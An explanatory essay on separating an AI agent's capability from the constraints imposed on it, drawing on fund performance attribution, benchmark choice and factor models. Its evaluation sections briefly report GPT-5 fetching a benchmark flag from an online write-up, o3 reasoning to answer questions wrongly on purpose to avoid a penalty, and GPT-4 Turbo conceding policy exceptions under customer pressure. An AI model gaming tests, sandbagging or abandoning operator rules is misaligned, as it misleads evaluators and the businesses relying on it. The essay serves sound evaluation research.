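# Separating an AI Agent's Capability from the Constraints Imposed on It

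## What goes into an agent's score besides its capability?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action. Its core is a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A model on its own only returns text, so developers wrap it in software that turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or looking up an order. Researchers call this software the harness, or the scaffold. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one model plus "scaffolding software" with tools. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the harness as managing the model's context, tools and permissions, tracking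 the state of the work and handling recovery from errors. The actions take effect in an environment, such as a code repository, a web browser or a shop's order database.

Evaluators test agents by setting them tasks and counting successes, and the scores guide decisions about which agents to buy, release or restrict. A score depends on the agent's capability, but also on its instructions, the actions it was forbidden to take, and the cases it had to take on. AI evaluators have only recently begun to separate these factors. Investment analysts have faced the same problem for much longer, because they judge fund managers who must follow their clients' rules.

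### What a task benchmark reports

Most scores come from a task benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) counts a benchmark as an agent benchmark when its tasks take several steps, involve tools or an environment, and are graded by a program. SWE-bench, one of the best known, has 2,294 problems from real software projects, and a solution passes if the project's tests succeed afterwards. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines another, τ-Bench Airline, in which a second model plays an airline customer. The agent must talk with the customer, query a database and follow a policy document.

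A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators usually repeat each task, and the way they combine the results can greatly affect the score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of passing three attempts in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of passing at least one of the three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The higher figure is more relevant to a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, and the lower one to a business whose customers expect the same service every time.

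Anthropic also points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together. This made it hard for Moghadasi and Ghaderi to compare two reports on nominally the same model. The scores differed by around ten points, but the teams had used different scaffolds, and neither report gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

An agent's capability is what it can achieve on a kind of task when nothing outside it gets in the way, and none of these figures is the same thing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". A single run cannot show whether a system meets this definition, because an obstacle may make a capable agent fail and, as *Just aware enough* (2026)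 notes, a memorised answer may let an incapable one succeed. Evaluators therefore have to infer capability, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that they need varied performance data to do so.

### Three kinds of imposed constraint

Imposed constraints are limits that someone other than the agent has set. Suppose an online shop imposes three on an agent that answers customers' messages, or tickets. The first is an instruction, which sets the aim or manner of the work: the agent must offer an exchange before it offers a refund. The second is an action restriction, which removes some of the things the agent could otherwise do. Here, the shop forbids refunds more than 30 days after purchase. The third is required coverage, the set of cases the agent must handle and may not skip or abstain from. The shop requires an answer to every ticket, including angry or unintelligible ones.

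An action restriction can be a rule or a technical limit. If the shop writes the 30-day rule into the prompt, the agent could still issue a late refund, so compliance depends on the agent. If the shop programs the refund tool to reject old orders, the agent can't issue a late refund whatever it tries.

Budgets also constrain an agent. A limit of 20 steps prevents it from acting after the twentieth, and a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) has much the same effect. Restrictions of this kind also exist outside tests. NIST's notice lists tool and data restrictions, network permissions and human approval for consequential actions among the controls that operators might use to secure agents.

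It can be hard to tell a constraint from part of the environment. As a rule of thumb, a constraint is something a person could decide to lift without changing the tickets or the database.

### One number, four unknowns

Informally,

score = f(capability, constraints, environment, chance)

where the environment includes how hard the cases are and any faults in the database or the grader. An invented example shows why nobody can work backwards from the score alone. Say the shop's agent resolves 60 of 100 tickets. Let q be the share of tickets that anyone could resolve within the shop's rules, and p the probability that the agent resolves one of those. If it never resolves the others, its expected score is p × q, and

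0.60 = 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 1.00 × 0.60.

On the first reading, the agent is mediocre and the rules don't lower its score, while on the last it is flawless and the rules prevent it from giving 40 customers an acceptable answer. The environment affects the score through q, so a week with many late returns lowers the score even if the agent and the rules stay the same. The score also varies by chance. With 100 independent tickets, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a score of 55 or 65 on the next batch would not be unusual.

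More tickets would reduce the error from chance but would not separate p from q. To separate them, the evaluator needs either a run under different rules or some knowledge of what the existing rules permit. A feasible reference, which is a comparison policy that obeys the same constraints as the agent, provides that knowledge. It may be passive or the best possible policy. In the shop, a passive reference could be a script that sends each customer the relevant paragraph of the returns policy. If the script resolves 40 tickets and the best possible policy resolves 75, then the agent's 60 is 20 more than the script and 15 fewer than the best possible.

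AI evaluators already build something close to a feasible reference. Anthropic advises test designers to write a reference solution for each task, a known output that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. This solution is a feasible reference only if its author worked within the agent's limits. If an engineer wrote it with more time and better tools than the agent had, it proves that the grader works but doesn't show whether the agent had a fair chance.

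### Four mistaken conclusions

One error an evaluator can make by skipping this separation is *false incompetence*, concluding that an agent cannot do something when a constraint or a faulty test stopped it. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers. Among other faults, the grader had rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs to the test and a switch to a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because both changes were made at once, it is unclear how much of the shortfall the scaffold caused. Refusals can also be mistaken for incompetence. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which a model declined a task and the benchmark counted the refusal as a failed attempt.

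*False skill* is the opposite error, in which luck, an easy setting or a shortcut is mistaken for ability. Cybench, for example, is a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. NIST searched its own test records and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had downloaded the flag for one challenge from a write-up on the internet. Luck can also raise a score when the agent takes no shortcut. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) says that you can't tell from a single run's return whether an AI system that trades shares was skilled or lucky. Researchers seem to guard against false skill more than against its opposite. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), psychologists who test people worry both about students who pass by cheating and about students who fail through anxiety, whereas studies of language models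 look almost exclusively for the first kind of error.

The other two errors concern conduct. A misaligned agent competently pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. *False misalignment* means diagnosing an agent as misaligned when the real cause was an ambiguous, missing or contradictory instruction. If the shop's 30-day rule is in a document that the harness never loads, a refund on day 40 will look in the records as if the agent broke the rule. Anthropic reports a subtler case from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Several METR tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. An evaluator who saw only the results might have suspected the models that followed the instruction of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose.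 That suspicion would have had some basis, since Kirgis and colleagues also cite a documented case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty.

Finally, there is *false good behaviour*, where the evaluator credits the agent for avoiding misconduct that the limits or the setting prevented. An agent whose refund tool rejects old orders will never issue a late refund, whether or not it would if the tool allowed it. A setting that puts little pressure on the agent has a similar effect. On τ-Bench Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal reliability scores. But when Kirgis and colleagues looked at the conversations in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to give in. That difference would not have appeared if every customer had accepted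 the policy.

### The fund manager under a mandate

The closest well-studied case is the fund manager, who invests other people's money under a mandate. The mandate sets out in writing what the manager may hold, how much of it, and which portfolio the client will compare the result against. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment work, includes typical mandates. An easy one caps any one company at 8% of the portfolio and any one sector at 30%. A hard one lowers the company cap to 3.5% and also limits how far returns may stray from the index and how much the manager may trade. Some mandates require the fund to stay fully invested, so the manager cannot wait in cash when nothing looks worth buying. This resembles the shop's demand for an answer to every ticket.

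Finance and AI use the word "benchmark" for different things. In finance, it means a portfolio, typically a market index, whose return the client compares with the manager's. In AI, a task benchmark is a collection of problems with a scoring rule, and it need not include a comparison policy. A benchmark portfolio could therefore serve as the feasible reference, though it is often a poor one. *On Luck Versus Skill in Fund Performance* (2015) says that it should at least be investible, meaning that somebody could hold it. Even so, the manager being evaluated may not be allowed to hold an investible index.

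*Mutual Fund Performance* (Beber, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fund that must buy small, cheaply valued companies, remain fully invested and keep at least 60% of its companies among those that pay dividends. The obvious index for comparison is the Russell 2000 value index, but well under 60% of its companies pay dividends. A difference between the fund's return and the index's may therefore come from the fund's rules, the manager's skill or both. The paper proposes comparing each fund with a benchmark that follows that fund's own rules. Against these benchmarks, the funds' average underperformance shrank by 30 to 40%, and the ranking changed most among the top funds.

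AI evaluators can lift a restriction and rerun the same agent on the same tasks, whereas these analysts cannot replay last year's market with the same manager under a different mandate.

### Judging a system and judging a model

Whether someone needs the separation depends on what they want to know. The shop wants the agent's score with the shop's own rules, budget and customers, because that is the service it will get. Similarly, a saver choosing a fund receives its return, including the mandate's effect. But the fund's directors must decide whether the manager deserves to stay, and Beber and colleagues argue that this requires separating out the part of the result that the mandate produced. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that work through a command line. Systems should be compared as complete configurations of model, harness and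 runtime, but judging one component requires separating the contributions.

The same limit can therefore be a flaw in one evaluation and part of what another is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token budget that stops an agent midway through a simulated cyberattack. The budget distorts the score if the benchmark is presented as a measure of general capacity for such attacks. If the benchmark is presented as a measure of one model with one harness and one budget, the score is sound but may not hold in other settings. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, attribute much of the confusion about benchmarks to people treating such purposes as interchangeable. The draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* likewise starts with defining the evaluation's objective.

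Stating the purpose does not always cleanly separate capability from constraints. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) treats the ability to work amid divided authority, scattered knowledge and conflicting interests as a capability distinct from technical skill. On that view, an agent that finds a good answer for the customer within the 30-day rule shows an ability that a test without the rule would miss. Before trying to remove the effect of the constraints, an evaluator has to decide whether coping with them is part of the ability being tested.

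Separating capability from constraints matters most when assessing whether an agent is dangerous, because operators can loosen the constraints later. Apollo Research, which studies AI risk, distinguishes a system's affordances (the resources and opportunities available to it) from its absolute capabilities (everything it could do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Apollo recommends auditing any proposed change to the affordances. For the shop, that would mean testing the agent again before unlocking the refund tool, because the tickets it has handled so far don't show what it would do with that tool.

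## How do fund analysts split a return between the mandate and the manager?

A fund's active return is its return minus that of its benchmark portfolio. Analysts use performance attribution to divide the active return among the decisions that produced it. The technique developed around pension funds, where several parties share the decisions. In *Performance Attribution*, a history of the field, Bacon (2019) credits the British actuary J.P. Holbrook with an early version. In 1977, Holbrook distinguished policy (the proportions that a fund's trustees want to hold in each market in the long run) from strategy (temporary departures from those proportions) and selection (the choice of investments within each market). Trustees were responsible for policy, and many let their managers make selection decisions freely.

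The version most analysts use today comes from two American papers, Brinson and Fachler (1985) and the better-known *Determinants of Portfolio Performance* by Brinson, Hood and Beebower (1986). The 1986 paper addresses companies that sponsor pension plans. More than 80% of corporate plans with over $2 billion in assets had more than ten managers, and their sponsors needed a way to work out who was responsible for which part of the return.

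### Four portfolios, three effects

The method compares the real fund with imaginary ones that reflect only some of the decisions. Suppose the benchmark portfolio holds 30% technology shares, which return 20% over the year, and 70% other shares, which return 5%. The benchmark earns 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 5 = 9.5%. The client bans technology, so the manager puts everything into other shares and earns 7% on them. The active return is 7 − 9.5 = −2.5 percentage points, and a client who saw only that figure might dismiss the manager.

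Combining each set of weights with each set of returns gives four portfolios:

| | Benchmark's return in each sector | Manager's return in each sector |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's weights (30% technology, 70% other) | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Manager's weights (0% technology, 100% other) | 5.0% | 7.0% |

The manager held no technology shares, so has no return for that sector. The 10.9% assumes the benchmark's 20% return there, which avoids crediting or blaming the manager for choosing among shares the client had ruled out.

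In the formulas, small letters stand for the manager and capitals for the benchmark. In sector i, the weights are wᵢ and Wᵢ, the returns are rᵢ and Rᵢ, and Σ means adding up over all sectors:

allocation = Σ (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × Rᵢ

selection = Σ Wᵢ × (rᵢ − Rᵢ)

interaction = Σ (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × (rᵢ − Rᵢ)

Allocation measures the effect of holding more or less of a sector than the benchmark does. It is the return of the bottom-left portfolio minus that of the top-left one, or 5.0 − 9.5 = −4.5 points. Selection measures the effect of the manager's choice of shares within each sector, as if the manager had kept the benchmark's weights, and is 10.9 − 9.5 = +1.4. Interaction is the remainder, and it arises only in sectors where the manager's weight and return both differ from the benchmark's. The manager had 30 points more in other shares than the benchmark and beat that sector by 2 points, so interaction is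 0.30 × 2 = +0.6. The three effects add up to the active return of −2.5.

The effects add up exactly only within a single period. A fund that earns 10% in each of two years, against a benchmark that earns 5%, ends up 10.75 points ahead because returns compound, although the yearly differences sum to 10. Some analysts spread the extra 0.75 points over the effects with a smoothing formula. Others, including Bacon, prefer to measure active return as a ratio, which compounds without a remainder.

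### Who answers for the ban

The client is responsible for the −4.5 points because the client banned technology shares and the manager could do nothing about it. The manager's feasible reference is a passive portfolio of the other shares, which earned 5%, so the manager is 2 points ahead. The rule is to attribute the effect of a decision to the party who could have decided differently.

The arithmetic doesn't show who decided to avoid technology. The formulas use only weights and returns, which would be identical if the client had allowed technology and the manager had chosen to avoid it. Allocation would still be −4.5, but it would then measure the manager's own mistake. The analyst has to read the mandate to tell the two cases apart. The online shop's ticket records have the same gap, since they don't show whether a refund was refused because of the shop's rule or the agent's own choice.

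The rule also applies to gains. If technology had fallen by 10%, the benchmark would have earned 0.5% and the same ban would have produced an allocation effect of +4.5 points. The manager would have beaten the benchmark by 6.5 points, even though the manager's share picking had not changed. A client who excuses the manager for the loss the ban caused should not credit the manager with those 4.5 points.

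Most restrictions leave the manager some choice, so the allocation effect mixes the client's decisions with the manager's. Suppose the other shares are industrial companies (40% of the benchmark, returning 8%) and energy companies (30%, returning 1%). A passive portfolio that drops technology and keeps the remaining proportions still earns 5%. Suppose the manager instead splits the money equally between industry and energy, which would earn 4.5% at benchmark returns. The standard formula gives an allocation effect of −5.0 points. Adding the passive portfolio as an extra step attributes −4.5 points to the client and −0.5 to the manager. If the fund still earns 7%, the manager's choice of shares added 2.5 points. Holbrook's successive imaginary funds worked in much the same way, with one step for each decision. The analyst has to assume where the money barred from technology would have gone,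 and keeping the remaining proportions is only a convention.

Brinson and colleagues treat the choice of which asset classes to exclude as part of policy. If an analyst extends this to sectors, a client's ban on a sector belongs in the benchmark portfolio. The benchmark would then earn 5%, and the −4.5 would no longer be part of the manager's active return. In their own data, they could not always tell who had made each decision. They left out public and multi-employer plans because legal and other constraints might have dramatically altered what those plans held. They did not have the policy weights for the remaining plans, so they used each plan's average holdings over ten years. This was a reasonable substitute, but if a manager had freely avoided an asset class for the whole decade, its average weight would have been zero and they would have counted the avoidance as the sponsor's policy.

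Later writers have tried to attribute returns to specific decision-makers. *Attribution Hears a Who! The Case for Decision-Maker Based Attribution (Digest Summary)* (Gandhi, 2017) summarises a proposal that starts by mapping which people and bodies make decisions at a typical US public pension plan, and to whom they report. On this view, existing reports account for every hundredth of a percentage point but don't record who made the decision. The proposed report would list the value each party added, adjust it for risk and state how confident one can be that it reflects skill. That confidence estimate matters for the technology example too, since a 2-point lead over one year could easily be luck.

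Another approach is to leave out effects that nobody decided on. The draft *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025) from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, recommends presenting only effects that reflect the investment strategy, so a firm would report a currency effect only if it makes decisions about currencies. Spaulding (2025), a specialist in performance measurement, objected in a formal comment. If an American fund owns BMW shares and the report has no currency effect, the gain or loss from the euro's movement is counted under selection, where it looks like the manager's work. This objection is serious because the parts must add up to the total return, so any effect left out is counted in another part.

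### Dividing the blame between sectors

Many reports also show an allocation effect for each sector, and here two versions of the formula disagree. The version associated with the 1986 paper multiplies the difference in weight by the sector's return, as above. The Brinson–Fachler version multiplies it by the sector's return minus the return of the whole benchmark, R:

allocation in sector i = (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × (Rᵢ − R)

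Both sets of weights sum to 100%, so the differences in weight sum to zero and subtracting the constant R leaves the total unchanged. The sector figures can change a great deal:

| Allocation effect, in points | 1986 form | Brinson–Fachler form |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | −6.00 | −3.15 |
| Other shares | +1.50 | −1.35 |
| Total | −4.50 | −4.50 |

The 1986 form counts holding extra shares outside technology as a gain because those shares rose. But they rose by 5% while the benchmark rose by 9.5%, so moving money into them was a losing decision, and the Brinson–Fachler form counts it as a loss. In *Return Attribution*, a training text for performance analysts, Bacon and Wright (2012) give an example in which a manager holds too much of a health care sector that fell by 2% while the benchmark rose by 8.2%. The loss from that decision is 0.2 points in the 1986 form and 1.02 in the Brinson–Fachler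 form. They consider the Brinson–Fachler form closer to how managers think, since a manager tries to hold more of the sectors that will beat the benchmark, whether or not the market rises. Bacon doubts that the 1986 form was ever intended for single sectors, since the 1986 paper gave no formula for them.

The ban cost the fund 4.5 points, the total of both rows. An analyst can't get this figure from the technology row alone, in either form, because the ban also forced 30% of the money into other shares.

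### The disputed 0.6 points

Interaction is more disputed. The 1986 paper labelled it "other", and analysts still disagree about whether to report it separately. Bacon and Wright argue that it doesn't correspond to any decision, because no manager sets out to add value through interaction. Most managers (or the committees above them) first divide the money between sectors and then pick shares within each sector. Selection should therefore use the manager's actual weights, wᵢ × (rᵢ − Rᵢ), so that it includes the interaction. Campisi's *Debunking the Interaction Myth* goes further and calls interaction a spurious result of incorrect analysis.

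On the other side, Bacon reports the analyst Damien Laker's argument that interaction sometimes explains more of a result than the other two effects do. Spaulding accepts that interaction is not itself a decision but notes that it results from two decisions. His firm, the Spaulding Group, would prefer to analyze interaction and assign it case by case. Under the CFA Institute's draft guide, firms may combine interaction with selection or show it separately, but should not ignore it or split it evenly. Spaulding agreed with the two permitted options but thought the draft's description of interaction as "unintended" was biased. GIPS Standards' *Work in Process* page still listed the guide as in progress in autumn 2026.

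In the technology example, adding the 0.6 to selection gives the manager 2.0 points, exactly the lead over the feasible reference. This makes sense if the question is how well the manager did under the ban, because all the money was then in other shares and the manager earned 2 points more on it than a passive investor would have.

The client may instead want to know how much the ban reduced this particular manager's return. Without the ban, the manager could have held the benchmark's weights, matched the index in technology and earned the same 7% on other shares, for a total of 10.9%. The fund earned 7%, so the ban's effect was −3.9 points, made up of the allocation effect of −4.5 and the interaction effect of +0.6. A passive investor would have lost the full 4.5 points. A good stock-picker loses less because the money diverted from technology goes into shares where the picker has an advantage.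 Both answers are correct, but a report that used 2.0 for the manager and −3.9 for the ban would count the 0.6 twice.

Interaction is sometimes hard to credit to anyone. In Bacon and Wright's example, the manager picks badly among financial companies, earning 10% where the sector earned 12%, but holds 10 percentage points less of the sector than the benchmark does. Interaction is +0.2 points, a gain from giving a poor stock-picker less money. If the same person chose both the stocks and the size of the holding, adding this gain to selection reduces the loss attributed to bad picks from 0.6 points to 0.4. If a client's restriction kept the holding small, adding it to selection credits the manager for a limit someone else imposed.

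### A famous percentage and its misreading

In their 1986 paper, Brinson and colleagues applied their method to 91 large US corporate pension plans over the ten years from 1974. The plans would have averaged 10.11% a year if they had earned index returns at their usual asset weights, but they averaged 9.01%. Timing, the paper's word for allocation, lowered the average return by 0.66 points and selection lowered it by 0.36, with interaction accounting for most of the rest. The effect of active management varied widely between plans, lowering one plan's return by 4.17 points a year and raising another's by 3.69.

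*Determinants of Portfolio Performance* then measured how closely each plan's quarterly returns followed its policy return, using R², the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. The average R² was 93.6%, and the lowest was 75.5%. *Determinants of Portfolio Performance II* (Brinson, Singer and Beebower, 1991), an update covering 82 plans, found a similar result.

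Fund companies turned this into a claim about how much policy matters compared with the manager. *The Importance of Asset Allocation* collects examples. Fidelity told investors in 2000 that allocation explained 91.5% of "the difference between one portfolio's performance and another's", and Citibank said that it could account for "as much as 90% of a portfolio's performance". The studies had followed each plan over time. They had not compared plans with one another or calculated what share of the return came from policy, so they supported neither claim. But the 1991 abstract made the mistake easy by calling policy the "overwhelmingly dominant contributor to total return".

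A very good manager can have a high R². If a manager beat the policy return by exactly half a percentage point every quarter, R² would be 100%, because the two series would rise and fall together. The manager would still be adding about 2 percentage points a year.

In *Does Asset Allocation Policy Explain 40, 90, or 100 Percent of Performance?*, Ibbotson and Kaplan (2000) separated the questions that readers had confused. They studied ten years of data on 94 US mutual funds that held both shares and bonds, and five years of data on 58 pension funds.

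| Question | Mutual funds | Pension funds |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a typical fund's ups and downs does its policy explain? (median) | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| How much of the difference in return between funds do their policies explain? | 40% | 35% |
| How large is the policy return as a share of the fund's return? (mean) | 104% | 99% |

The top row confirms the original finding. Fidelity's claim concerned the middle row, where the correct figure was less than half as large. The bottom row is near 100% because the average fund earned about what its policy would have earned without active management. That figure is little help in judging any single manager, since good and bad results cancel out in the average.

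Even the top row reflects policy less than it seems to. When Ibbotson and Kaplan replaced each mutual fund's own policy with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the average R² fell only from 81.4% to 75.2%, so most of the fit came from being in the market at all. The middle row depends on how active the managers are. Ibbotson and Kaplan recalculated it for hypothetical funds that strayed half as far from their policies, and the 40% rose to 81%. For funds that strayed one and a half times as far, it fell to 14%.

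Xiong, Ibbotson and colleagues (2010), in *The Equal Importance of Asset Allocation and Active Management*, removed the market's movement before comparing policy with active management. Among 4,641 US share funds, policy explained 48% of the remaining variation over time, active management 41%, and interaction the rest. When they compared the funds with one another in each of 120 months, policy explained between roughly zero and 90% of the differences, depending on the month. A figure from any one period is therefore a poor guide to how much managers matter in general.

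## How does the wrong benchmark create false skill or hide real skill?

Performance attribution takes the benchmark portfolio as given and divides the active return, the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's, into parts. If the benchmark is a poor match, the parts still add up to the active return, but the part credited to the manager may have nothing to do with the manager. In the late 1970s the economist Richard Roll argued that the problem is more fundamental than careless choices of index.

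### Roll's contest

Roll (1978), in *Ambiguity when Performance is Measured by the Securities Market Line*, imagines a contest among money managers. Each contestant picks a portfolio from the same list of assets. The judges observe the returns over several periods, name winners and losers, and start another round. After several rounds, they declare that the consistent winners are superior managers.

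The judges have to allow for risk, because anyone can earn more on average by taking more of it. The standard allowance at the time came from the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), a theory in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the whole market. The judges choose an index to represent the market and calculate each portfolio's beta, which is the covariance of its returns with the index's returns, divided by the variance of the index. The securities market line then gives the return that a portfolio with that beta should have earned:

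expected return = cash return + beta × (index return − cash return)

The distance between a portfolio's actual return and this line is its alpha. A positive alpha counts as skill.

Roll's objection depends on whether the index is efficient, meaning that no other mix of the same assets and cash had a higher average return for the same variability. Roll (1977) had already shown mathematically, in *A Critique of the Asset Pricing Theory's Tests*, that if the index was efficient over the period, every portfolio of those assets lies exactly on the line. Every contestant's alpha is then zero. Alphas can differ from zero only if the index was inefficient, in which case a different mix of the same assets would have beaten it. Roll asks what would then justify using the index as the standard.

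A hypothetical example shows how rankings can reverse. Suppose large-company shares and small-company shares both earn 6% a year more than cash, are equally volatile, and have a correlation of 0.5. One fund holds all the large companies and another holds all the small ones, so neither manager has picked individual shares.

| Index the judges use | Large-company fund | Small-company fund |
|---|---|---|
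| Large companies | beta 1.0, alpha 0 | beta 0.5, alpha +3 |
| Small companies | beta 0.5, alpha +3 | beta 1.0, alpha 0 |
| Half of each | beta 1.0, alpha 0 | beta 1.0, alpha 0 |

Against the large-company index, the small-company fund has a beta of 0.5, so the line predicts 3% above cash. The fund earned 6%, and the judges credit it with 3 points of skill. If they switch to the small-company index, they credit the other fund with 3 points instead. Only the half-and-half index is efficient. It also earns 6% but is less volatile, because its two halves partly offset each other. Neither fund shows any skill against it.

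Ferguson (1980), in *Performance Measurement Doesn't Make Sense*, took the result further, concluding that the rankings are as arbitrary as the choice of reference portfolio, since the right choice can produce virtually any set of alphas. Other economists tried to defend the line. Roll (1979), in *A reply to Mayers and Rice (1979)*, answered one such attempt by saying that the judges still had to choose an index, and that this choice created the ambiguity.

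Later theory mostly supported Roll. Dybvig and Ross (1985), in *The Analytics of Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line*, proved that when the index is inefficient, both efficient and inefficient portfolios can lie above or below the security market line. If the line starts from the return on an actual riskless asset, efficient portfolios must lie above it, but arbitrarily inefficient ones can too.

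A manager with real skill can also fall below the security market line. In a companion paper, *Differential Information and Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line*, Dybvig and Ross considered a manager who knows more than the person measuring performance. A manager who foresees the market's best months might hold far more shares in those months. An observer who sees only the returns can mistake the extra swings for extra risk and estimate too high a beta.

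*The market portfolio may be mean/variance efficient after all* (Levy and Roll, 2010) softens one part of the critique. It found that slight changes to the estimated returns and risks, well within the margin of error, are enough to make a market index efficient. The index might therefore be a sound benchmark, but by Roll's mathematics, many of the alphas measured against it would then be estimation error.

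In *Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, Lehmann and Modest (1985) ranked funds under several benchmarks and found little similarity between the rankings. Grinblatt and Titman compared 279 mutual funds and 109 passive portfolios in *Do Benchmarks Matter?*. They found that different performance measures generally led to similar conclusions when they used the same benchmark, but changing the benchmark could change the conclusion even when the measure stayed the same.

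### Alpha with more than one factor

Analysts have tried to reduce the ambiguity by comparing each fund with several passive portfolios at once. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, use this regression:

Rᵢₜ − R_fₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ(R_Mₜ − R_fₜ) + sᵢSMBₜ + hᵢHMLₜ + mᵢMOMₜ + eᵢₜ

The left side is fund i's return in month t minus the return on US Treasury bills, which stand in for cash. The right side has four passive series, or factors:

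- R_M − R_f is the market's return above cash.
- SMB, "small minus big", is the return on small companies minus that on large ones.
- HML, "high minus low", is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value, called value shares, minus that on expensive ones, called growth shares.
- MOM, for momentum, is the return on recent winners minus that on recent losers.

The regression finds the slopes b, s, h and m that best fit the fund's monthly returns. These slopes describe a passive mix with the same exposures as the fund. The intercept a estimates alpha, the fund's average monthly return beyond that of the mix. The last term, e, is the month-to-month remainder, which averages zero. Researchers have since run such regressions on AI trading agents.

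Suppose that over ten years large companies earn 6% a year more than cash and small companies earn 9% more. A fund of small-company shares earns 9.2% more. If the analyst uses only a large-company index, and the fund's slope on it is 1.1, then

alpha = 9.2 − 1.1 × 6 = +2.6 points a year.

Adding a size factor, worth 9 − 6 = 3 points a year, changes the picture. If both slopes are now 1.0,

alpha = 9.2 − 1.0 × 6 − 1.0 × 3 = +0.2 points a year.

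The large-company index made an ordinary fund look skilled, but it could also hide skill. Suppose small companies earn only 3% above cash over the next ten years, and a manager beats them by 1.5 points, earning 4.5% above cash. With the same slopes, alpha is 4.5 − 6.6 = −2.1 against the large-company index and 4.5 − 6 + 3 = +1.5 with the size factor, so a client who relied on the first figure would fire a good manager.

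Something similar happens with real funds. In *Luck versus Skill*, a commentary on Fama and French's paper, Cochrane and Moskowitz point out that a substantial group of funds appears to have skill when the market is the only factor. They identify these as value funds. Most of this apparent skill disappears once the regression includes the return on value shares.

Adding factors to a benchmark means deciding which returns a manager should get no credit for. Fama and French include momentum without deciding whether its returns are a reward for risk or a pricing mistake. Cochrane and Moskowitz explain that such factors are included because the investor wants to know whether the manager delivers something that a cheap mechanical strategy couldn't. They also acknowledge a weakness in this reasoning, since an investor who has never thought about value shares, or can't trade them cheaply, does gain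 from a manager who buys them. The same fund could therefore have a positive alpha for one investor and none for another.

### Benchmarks that funds choose for themselves

Most savers see the index named in a fund's prospectus (the document that describes the fund to investors), never a four-factor regression. The fund company usually chooses that index. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, compared these choices with what diversified US share funds held. Almost a third of the active funds named an index that did not match their style, by company size or by value and growth. Small-company funds tended to be mismatched on size, and value funds on value.

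Sensoy also found that funds that beat their declared index attracted more new money afterwards, even after controlling for performance measures that better fitted the fund's style. These extra flows did not look like a rational response to skill. In the invented example, a small-company fund that named the large-company index would advertise a lead of 3.2 points a year, though investors could have earned nearly all of that lead by buying small companies themselves.

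Sensoy's evidence is consistent with funds choosing mismatched indexes to attract money. It doesn't prove intent, since a fund may also name a famous index out of habit or drift away from an index that once fitted. In each case, the comparison has the same effect on an investor who reads it.

### Passive indices that appear skilled

A simple way to check a measure of skill is to apply it to something that has none. Cremers, Petajisto and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Should Benchmark Indices Have Alpha?*, did this with the standard factor models. They treated well-known indices as if they were funds and estimated their alphas, which should be about zero. From 1980 to 2005, the four-factor model gave the S&P 500 an alpha of about +0.8% a year and the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, about −2.4%.

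A manager who only copied the S&P 500 would thus have looked skilled, and a small-company manager had to beat the Russell 2000 by more than two points a year just to reach a measured skill of zero. Cremers and colleagues trace the distortion mainly to how researchers build the factors. SMB, for example, is a simple average across small growth, middling and value companies, minus the same average for large ones. Small value companies therefore count for far more than their share of the market's value, and they did unusually well in this period. Cremers and colleagues favour replacing the academic factors with common indices that people can buy.

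*Passive versus Active Fund Performance* uses real index funds for a similar check. It compares the best active funds with the best index funds, some of which also show high alphas, instead of testing whether the active funds' alphas are above zero. The lead of the top active funds shrinks in this comparison, and it disappears after an adjustment for the risk that the factors don't explain.

### Matching each holding

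Regressions need a long history of returns, and they assume that the fund's exposures stay fairly stable. Daniel, Grinblatt and colleagues (1997), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Performance with Characteristic-Based Benchmarks*, started from the fund's holdings instead. They sorted all US shares into five groups by company size, split each of these into five by the ratio of accounting value to market value, and split each of those into five by the past year's return. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 groups, and every share the fund holds has a passive group of similar shares for comparison. The measure of stock picking is

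selectivity = Σ wⱼ × (rⱼ − Gⱼ)

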